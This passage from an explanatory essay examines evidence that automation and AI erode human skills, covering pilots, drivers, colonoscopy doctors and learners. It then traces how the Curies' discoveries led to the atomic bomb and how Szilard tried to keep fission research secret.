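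Automation may not have to cause this loss. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match). Pilots who follow what the computer is doing may therefore keep the skill, though the link could also arise because weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument faults handled the three failures no better than other pilots, perhaps because airline training repeats the same few familiar faults.

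### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the pilots of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris faced false airspeed readings over the Atlantic. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. None of the speed displays was wrong for much longer than a minute. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly safely. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

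Much of this matches Bainbridge's description. The crew were surprised, had to take over at once and could not make sense of the feedback. The cockpit display showed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning was also confusing, because the computers were designed to reject the data behind it whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could stop while the aircraft was still stalled. The automation did not override the pilots, however, since the control surfaces moved as they commanded.

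The crash is weaker evidence that automation destroys skills people already have. The investigators found that the copilots had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually or follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so they can't have lost those skills. Their training met the regulations of the time, which were based on the assumption that a crew would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. That assumption might have held if pilots had flown the aircraft by hand at that altitude every week.

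The courts are still deciding who was responsible for the missing skill. Air France and Airbus blamed pilot error, and a court acquitted both in 2023, but the Paris appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, as AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports. An individual pilot cannot decide how much high-altitude practice an airline provides.

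### Search engines and satellite navigation

Psychologists have looked for similar effects in everyday life, with less convincing results. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on a modern version of Plato's story about memory. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase it remembered more than those who believed the computer would save it. In another, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colours in which words such as "Google" appeared. The researchers took the delay to mean that these people were already thinking of looking up the answers.

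Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming experiment in 2018, as part of a project to check 21 social science findings, and did not find the effect. The project did not repeat the typing experiment, though people often cite it as a failure to replicate the whole article. Even if the typing result is sound, it shows only that people make less effort to remember what they expect to find again. Someone who never learned her sister's number because it is in her phone could probably still learn it in a minute.

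There is some evidence that people's navigation skills decline as they use satellite navigation. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime.

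These drivers chose how much to use satellite navigation, so people who were already poor navigators may have relied on it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because the heavier users had not reported a worse sense of direction. Their argument depends on people judging their own sense of direction well, and 13 people are too few to settle the question.

### Doctors who work with AI

The study that did most to raise concern about deskilling through AI comes from Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than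 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the system was in place, they used it on some days and worked without it on others.

The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

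Other changes at the clinics are a more serious problem. The study was retrospective, and doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working more hurriedly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

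The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But it is harder to interpret because, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, compared with 28.4% without AI in the earlier one. If their patients and working conditions had stayed the same, AI should have raised the rate above the old level. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI could not make up the difference, or something else at the clinics had lowered detection for everyone, which would also account for some of the drop in unaided examinations. It is also unclear how much the drop harmed patients, because the average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

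A newer and larger study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rates were:

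| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This study was not randomised either, but it was planned in advance and compared each doctor's earlier and later results. It also sets a fairly tight limit on the size of any loss. The Norwegian confidence intervals exclude a fall in the odds of finding a polyp of more than 24% for experienced doctors and 21% for inexperienced ones. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

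Both results could be right. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect help may look less carefully on days without it and recover once they know it is gone, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

However, the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The study of them also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors overlook most easily. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, and some did only a few examinations in the last phase, either of which could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues,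 2025) even reports that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, though it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

### People who learn with AI

Trials with learners have a cleaner design because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave one group an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice, another a version designed to give hints, and a third no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but in a later exam without it, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The version with hints raised practice marks even more and avoided most of the drop in exam marks.

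*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar trial with programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. According to Engineer's Codex, 26 worked with an AI assistant and 26 without one. Both groups then took a quiz. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that those who had used AI scored about 50%, compared with 65% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong.

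The harm depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin found six patterns of use, and in three of them people stayed mentally engaged and still learned, according to the abstract quoted in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*. But participants chose their own pattern, so those who learned more may already have been better at asking questions. The trial was small, covered a single library, and did not test whether those who learned less would have caught up after a month on the job.

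The largest of the new trials tested people on something they already knew. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, while those who had worked alone solved 74%. The AI group also skipped problems more often (20% against 11%).

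That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Weak students therefore stayed in the AI group but were removed from the other one. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a test given before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

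In the second experiment's AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. They did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Like the programmers, these participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is not randomised.

The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The people who copied answers had missed a round of practice that the others had just completed, and had perhaps become less willing to make an effort, especially as the researchers paid them the same whether or not they answered correctly. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months of use, which is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

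All three randomised trials therefore measure missed practice or a skill never acquired. The evidence that people lose skills they already have comes from non-randomised studies of pilots, drivers and doctors, and the best study of doctors found no lasting loss. This makes the dependence argument stronger for the next generation than for the present one, much as Bainbridge expected. None of these studies shows full dependence. The Polish doctors still found adenomas without AI, and most of the pilots could have landed.

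### Is a lost skill a fair price?

Few people can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. If a tool is reliable and does the job much better, losing the old skill may be acceptable. This argument deserves serious attention in medicine, where the gains can be large. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, which suggests the radiologists were not missing more of the dangerous ones.

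For colonoscopy, one can estimate how often doctors must use AI for its benefit to outweigh the loss of skill. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight percentage points. Suppose that getting used to AI also lowers doctors' detection rate without it by six points, as the Polish figures suggest. If they use AI for a share *p* of their patients, they find more adenomas overall when 8*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 43%. A clinic that almost always has AI available would therefore find many more adenomas, even if the deskilling is real.

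The answer depends on where the eight points come from. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already got worse through using AI, which would make AI look better than it is. If that explained six of the eight points, AI would add only two points to the doctors' original performance, and they would need it for more than 75% of patients to make up for the skill they had lost. Zhou thinks this suspicion is hard to support without checking how each trial was run.

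Averages like these are a poor guide when a failure is rare but catastrophic. If the AI in a clinic stops working, the doctor can carry on at a slightly lower standard or postpone the examination, but the crew of Air France 447 could do neither. Greater reliability doesn't solve the problem, because it also reduces the practice people get. A failure that affects everyone at once is worse, since nobody can bring in skilled colleagues from elsewhere, as the people in Forster's story discovered. In such cases people need regular practice without the tool, and if that practice costs more than the tool saves, the tool isn't worth using.

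The reply also fails when people have to judge what the machine produces. Someone who can't estimate can tell when a calculator is dead, but won't notice that he has typed an extra zero. Sánchez describes experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to catch an assistant's mistakes.

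Hospitals have to find out whether an AI system works on their own patients, even if it outperforms doctors in a trial. In a trial of difficult diagnoses that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently made its answers worse, which could be an argument for people to stop checking. But the trial used written cases to which the researchers knew the answers. Sánchez also describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. Independent researchers found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

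The researchers discovered this by comparing the system's predictions with what happened to patients, which didn't require them to be better than the system at the bedside. Such audits can replace much individual skill when results arrive soon and are easy to count, but they still depend on some people who can establish the right answer independently. A hospital that lets AI read every mammogram will need radiologists who can look at an old image and decide whether a cancer was already visible. Today's radiologists learned to do that by reading mammograms themselves.

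## How did the Curies' research come to serve a weapon?

Unlike deskilling, which affects the people who use a tool, repurposing affects the people whose work made the tool possible. Marie and Pierre Curie are among the best-known examples. In 1898 they discovered polonium and radium while trying to explain why some minerals gave off more radiation than expected. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had polonium at its centre. Like the Curies, most of the people who made the discoveries connecting these two events were not thinking about weapons.

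### Radioactivity and radium

In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel found that uranium gives off rays that pass through black paper and mark a photographic plate. Marie Curie measured how well these rays made air conduct electricity. The effect depended on how much uranium a sample contained, not on which other elements the uranium had combined with. She concluded that the rays came from the atoms themselves, as she explained in her second Nobel Prize lecture, *Radium and the New Concepts in Chemistry* (Marie Curie, 1911). She called the property radioactivity.

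Some samples of pitchblende, a uranium ore, were about four times as radioactive as uranium oxide. The Curies suspected that the ore contained an unknown element, so they separated it chemically and measured the radioactivity of each portion. They found two new elements, polonium in the portion containing bismuth and radium in the portion containing barium. A ton of raw material held only a few tenths of a gram of radium. Because radium behaves so much like barium, Marie Curie had to crystallise the mixture thousands of times to get a very pure radium salt.

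In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays warmer than its surroundings. In his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium* (1905), Curie put the heat at about 100 calories per gram per hour, enough to bring the radium's own weight in water from freezing to boiling. A fire gives off more heat but soon burns out. Radium's heat had not declined after several years, so atoms had to contain far more energy than any fuel. The physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy explained that radioactive atoms release this energy as they turn into other elements.

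Nobody could speed up radioactive decay. Soddy also pointed out that, unlike in an ordinary explosive, the breakup of one radioactive atom did not set off the next, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission.

### The neutron and artificial radioactivity

Radium and polonium also gave physicists fast, positively charged particles, called alpha particles, to fire at other atoms. In 1919 Rutherford reported that alpha particles could break up the nuclei (the small, dense cores) of nitrogen atoms. But nuclei are positively charged too, so they repel alpha particles, and heavy nuclei repel them most strongly.

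James Chadwick, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, identified a better projectile, the neutron, in 1932. It has almost the same mass as a hydrogen nucleus but no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel it. Chadwick produced neutrons by letting alpha particles from polonium strike beryllium, a light metal. The Curies' daughter Irène and her husband Frédéric Joliot had just done similar experiments in Paris but had misread their results. Atomic Archive's *Frédéric Joliot-Curie* calls their work an essential step towards the neutron's discovery.

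Two years later the couple made a major discovery of their own when they aimed alpha particles at aluminium and found that it kept emitting particles after they removed the source, at a rate that halved every three minutes. Some of the aluminium had turned into a radioactive form of phosphorus. To prove it, they had to dissolve the foil and separate the phosphorus in about six minutes, before too much of it decayed, as Frédéric Joliot described in their joint *Conférence Nobel* (1935). According to the Académie des sciences' *Frédéric Joliot*, they announced the result on 15 January 1934, less than four days after first observing it, and Rutherford wrote to say that he had looked for the effect without success.

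People could now make radioactive elements as well as find them. Marie Curie lived to see this but died that July, more than four years before anyone knew that a uranium nucleus could split.

### Fission and the chain reaction

In Rome, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues fired neutrons at one element after another to see which became radioactive. Uranium produced several new kinds of radioactivity, which most physicists attributed to elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea, since all known nuclear reactions chipped off only small fragments.

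In Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann thought that one of the products was radium. To isolate it, they mixed it with barium and tried to separate the two by repeated crystallisation, much as Marie Curie had done. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. In December 1938 they reluctantly accepted that the product was barium, which has little more than half the atomic weight of uranium.

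Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany, worked out the explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. A neutron can make a uranium nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid, until the positive charges at either end push it apart. Frisch called this "fission", the biologists' word for cell division. Splitting one nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, compared with only a few for the most energetic chemical reactions.

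Fission is useful as a source of power only because it can sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each fission split other nuclei and the process continues by itself. Otherwise, people would have to supply a neutron for every nucleus. If every fission releases two neutrons and each splits another nucleus, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and ten rounds after the first there are 1,024. After about 80 rounds, the chain has split as many nuclei as there are in a kilogram of uranium. The German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated in 1939 that a large enough mass would be used up in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

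In practice, many neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. If 1,000 fissions lead to only 900 in the next round and 810 in the one after, the chain reaction dies out after about 10,000 fissions. If 1,000 lead to 1,100, it keeps growing. Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself therefore depended on how many neutrons each fission released. In March and April 1939, teams in New York and Paris estimated the average at 2 and 3.5, respectively. The correct figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction can continue even if some neutrons are lost.

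This still did not tell anyone how to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) lists the discoveries a bomb required and stresses that no single one was enough. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler showed that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Other physicists later realised that a reactor could turn the common kind of uranium into plutonium, a new element that would also split. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons.

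### Polonium in the bomb

Radium, one of the elements the Curies discovered, contributed to the bomb mainly as a research tool. Time's *Great Accident*, a news report on fission, explained that experimenters could get neutrons by exposing beryllium to radon, the gas that radium gives off. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard borrowed money from friends to rent radium for his neutron experiments in New York.

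The Nagasaki bomb contained polonium, though the polonium supplied almost none of the explosive energy. Ordinary explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction could grow in it. The reaction had to begin at the right instant, so the designers put a small neutron source in the middle of the ball. As the explosives crushed this source, polonium and beryllium mixed and released neutrons, as they had in Chadwick's experiment. According to an official history quoted by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the work on polonium was "perhaps essential to the success of that bomb".

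In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, put Charles Thomas, a research director at the Monsanto chemical company, in charge of producing polonium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dayton, OH* recounts that Thomas persuaded his mother-in-law to lend the family's private playhouse in Ohio for the work. Most of the polonium came from bismuth irradiated in a nuclear reactor, since ore contains far too little. The people who made it relied on decades of physics that the Curies had not known in 1898.

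### What people foresaw

Pierre Curie gave his lecture in Stockholm in June 1905, speaking for himself and Marie. Near the end he warned that a person who carried a little radium in a pocket for a few hours would feel nothing but would develop a sore about two weeks later, and that longer exposure could kill. He said radium might become very dangerous in criminal hands, and asked whether humanity was ready to profit from knowing nature's secrets. His example was Alfred Nobel's explosives, which had made wonderful work possible but were also a terrible means of destruction for the "great criminals" who led nations into war. He concluded that, like Nobel, he believed people would gain more good than harm from new discoveries.

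Curie was right that people might misuse his work, but the only danger he described was radium's effect on the body, and he did not mention a bomb. He supported his optimism only by pointing to the useful things that radium and explosives had already done. He died in a street accident the next year. His forecast is still hard to judge, because radiation has saved many cancer patients but the worst harm from nuclear weapons may still be to come.

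Others came closer to predicting the weapon. In 1903 Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. However, neither knew of a process that would release the energy.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which his colleagues fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. Each nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in almost six million times as much energy as they got out.

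Badash and colleagues quote one version of the speech in which Rutherford limited his claim to the means and knowledge available at the time. Two days later, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in his native New Zealand, omitted this caution and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

According to the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was hiding his fear of a new weapon. There is some evidence for this, since Rutherford told a senior British defence official around 1930 that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's security. But in a public lecture in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them cheaply. He more likely meant what he said about protons and was unsure about neutrons, because a man trying to hide the danger would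 hardly have drawn attention to the most promising route.

The moonshine remark annoyed Szilard, who had recently fled to London from Germany and had read Wells's novel. While walking through the city, he realised that an element that released two neutrons after absorbing one could sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to prevent its publication. He was right about the process but wrongly expected it to work with beryllium. Leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable, and they were correct about the materials he had in mind.

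Frédéric Joliot also foresaw nuclear chain reactions before anyone had found a way to start one. In his half of the 1935 Nobel lecture, he predicted that scientists would achieve explosive chain reactions and release enormous amounts of usable energy. He added that if the reaction spread to every element on the planet, it would cause a cataclysm. He expected researchers to attempt such reactions anyway and hoped they would take precautions. Four years later he led the Paris team that measured the neutrons.

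### "It can't happen"

Jean Harrington's *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (*Scientific American*, May 1940) assured readers that a runaway chain reaction was very unlikely. Joliot's French team had tested a large mass of uranium under water, and Harrington wrote that the reaction ran down "like an unwound clock". The physicists cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but most scientists apparently thought it was true in general.

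The experiment itself was sound. The Fermat's Library notes on Harrington's article explain that ordinary water slows neutrons, which helps them split uranium, but also absorbs too many. Heavy water and very pure graphite absorb far fewer. In December 1942, Fermi's team used graphite to produce a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago.

Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, analyses the mistake in a commentary that borrows Harrington's title, *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*. Harrington assumed that what was true under one set of conditions would hold under others. Sandberg argues that this assumption is safe only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly beyond them. Neither was true of uranium, because engineers could choose a better material to slow the neutrons or replace natural uranium with something that splits more easily. The supposed impossibility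 must also be relevant to the danger.

Chain reactions had already occurred in nature. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained slow chain reactions about two billion years earlier, when natural uranium contained more uranium-235. Rutherford had once told a friend that he slept soundly because, if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet.

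Harrington's article also left out a calculation she could not have known about. Frisch and Peierls had made it by the time the article appeared, but they had given it to the British government instead of publishing it. Sandberg calls the article an honest account of what people knew, which is fair if it means what the public knew. Two months later the same magazine published *Is Atomic Energy Nearer?* (Copperud, 1940) with a less confident subheading, which warned that new findings might "alter the picture".

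Sandberg sees the same mistake in arguments that AI will remain safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. An unreliable system may be like uranium in ordinary water, with each improvement leading to less than one further improvement of the same size, but a better method could change that. The comparison shows that unreliability is a bad reason for confidence, but it does not show that AI will improve explosively. AI researchers also lack a measure as simple as the neutron count that let physicists settle their question.

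### Why Curie and Oppenheimer are different cases

The Curies were studying a property of matter, and others put that knowledge to military use decades later. People often group Robert Oppenheimer with Marie Curie as scientists who lost control of what they had created, but his work was not repurposed as the Curies' was. In 1942 he took charge of a project to design and build atomic bombs, and the bombs worked as intended. Whatever control he lost was over what governments did with them.

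Project Ploughshares' *AI's Oppenheimer moment?* asks whether the scientists who worked to release atomic energy could have foreseen where their research was leading and done something to limit it. The scientists at Los Alamos knew where it was leading because they were there to build a bomb, but the Curies could not have known in 1898, when nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. A company that sets out to build AI more capable than people is in a position more like Oppenheimer's. The researchers who first described brain cells mathematically in the 1940s, and so helped make modern AI possible, are closer to the Curies.

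### Inventors who expected peace

Some inventors knew that armies would use their work and hoped it would reduce bloodshed. Dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* collects several examples. Richard Gatling, who invented an early rapid-fire gun during the American Civil War, reasoned that if one soldier could do the work of a hundred, countries would need much smaller armies and fewer men would die of wounds and disease. But armies did not shrink, and more than 60 million men served in the First World War. Gatling wrongly assumed that generals wanted a fixed amount of firepower, when a general whose enemy also has the gun will want both the gun and the hundred men.

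In 1876 Nobel told Bertha von Suttner, who later became a peace campaigner, that he would like to invent something so destructive that wars would become impossible. He thought dynamite was too weak. He later worked on military explosives, and suggested that germ weapons would end war by putting civilians at home in as much danger as soldiers. His idea resembles nuclear deterrence, and the great powers have avoided fighting one another directly on a large scale since 1945. But deterrence works only while every leader who has the weapon is afraid to use it.

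Hiram Maxim invented the first fully automatic machine gun in the 1880s. When someone asked whether it would make war more terrible, he reportedly gave the same answer, that it would make war impossible. It is hard to know how much he meant it, since he also liked to say that an acquaintance had advised him to get rich by helping Europeans cut one another's throats.

The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont changed his mind more than once about using aircraft in war. In 1904 he suggested using airships for reconnaissance and against submarines. During the First World War he proposed a fleet of aeroplanes to patrol the coasts of the Americas and keep European powers away. After the war he asked the League of Nations to ban aircraft as weapons, and offered a 10,000-franc prize for the best essay in favour of a ban. He died in 1932, perhaps by suicide, soon after seeing aircraft used in a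 Brazilian civil conflict.

These men expected military use, which would have surprised the Curies, but they still misjudged its consequences.

The German chemist Fritz Haber directed the military use of chemistry himself. Before the First World War he had found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, which led to cheap fertiliser and helped Germany make explosives. In April 1915 he supervised the army's release of chlorine gas at Ypres, in Belgium. His work had not escaped his control in that case, but chemists at his institute later worked on cyanide pesticides, and that line of research produced Zyklon B. The Nazis used it to murder about a million people, most of them Jews. Haber, who was born Jewish, had died in exile in 1934, and some of his relatives were among the victims.

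### Why discoverers rarely keep control

Scientists publish their results so that others can check and use them, which means giving up control from the start. The Curies also chose not to patent their method of extracting radium. A patent could have earned them money from manufacturers, but it would not have stopped a government at war from using the method.

Once a result is public, other people can usually repeat it. Frisch confirmed fission with a physical experiment in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939. A team at Columbia University did so on 25 January, and groups in Washington and Baltimore followed three days later. In California, the physicist Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper and saw the effect in his laboratory the next day. An editorial in *Scientific American* that July said that a physicist cannot control his discoveries after releasing them because he is "far outnumbered".

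Keeping quiet may only delay a discovery. Gerhard Schmidt, in Germany, found independently of Marie Curie that thorium is radioactive, so somebody else would probably have found radium before long. Counting the neutrons from fission was harder, and Weart found that only the teams in Paris and New York were attempting it in early 1939. So few people might have kept their results secret for a while, but an attempt to organise this failed.

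The hardest problem is that the harmful step often comes from a later discovery. To withhold radium because of the bomb, the Curies would have had to foresee the neutron, fission and the chain reaction. By 1939 many physicists could see the danger, but they knew enough that the work could continue without any one of them. Even Szilard, who saw the danger earliest, nearly gave up on the chain reaction too soon. In the last days of 1938, after indium had also failed to produce one, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Hahn and Strassmann had just found barium in their uranium, which was evidence of fission, and a month later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

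## How much control did Oppenheimer and his colleagues keep over the bomb?

For a few months in 1939, a handful of physicists in New York and Paris could decide when the rest of the world would learn whether a chain reaction was possible. Leo Szilard tried hardest to use that power. Six years later, he could not get a petition to the president before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

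Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, who had also just arrived in New York, and suggested keeping fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart. Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and thought caution meant playing the possibility down. Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that AI researchers and AI safety experts misunderstand each other in the same way over the word "conservative".

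On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and said he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in March he, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia University had found the same thing. They sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted that he was outvoted, and asked the journal to delay publication.

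The French paper did not say how many neutrons each fission released, so physicists could still keep that number secret. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did a rival group in Washington, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

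Joliot's team refused. Weart gives several reasons, most of them sensible. Joliot believed in open science. The team needed money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if someone else published first. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. The request also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written. An American news service had also reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons, which made the French think the secret was already out. Szilard replied that these were a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot decided to publish. The paper with his team's neutron count appeared on 22 April.

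Within days of Joliot's publication, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, states that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That is a little too strong, because Weart describes officially supported research into nuclear energy rather than weapons programmes, and is unsure how much the paper influenced the Soviet Union.

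Ord uses this kind of decision to explain the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of several groups can publish, the group that is most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone, even when most of the others would rather wait. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting a vote, but nobody could make the group in Paris accept one.

Weart thinks the scheme came very close to succeeding. It could not have kept the secret for long, because Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction soon after hearing about fission. But a short delay might have been enough, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing such work when war began in September. A delay of little more than four months would have kept the French result out of print.

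The United States was still neutral, and American physicists went on publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. In the spring of 1940 he asked Fermi to withhold the finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper but eventually complied. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, at Princeton, to delay a paper on the element later called plutonium. Then two physicists at Berkeley, who had missed the connection with fission, published the first step towards making plutonium. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, to set up a committee that screened American fission papers before publication. Physicists ran the committee without government participation.

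Keeping the graphite result secret may have been Szilard's most valuable success. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and relied on scarce heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. However, Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in a prominent American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently did not notice, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too, had it been published. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

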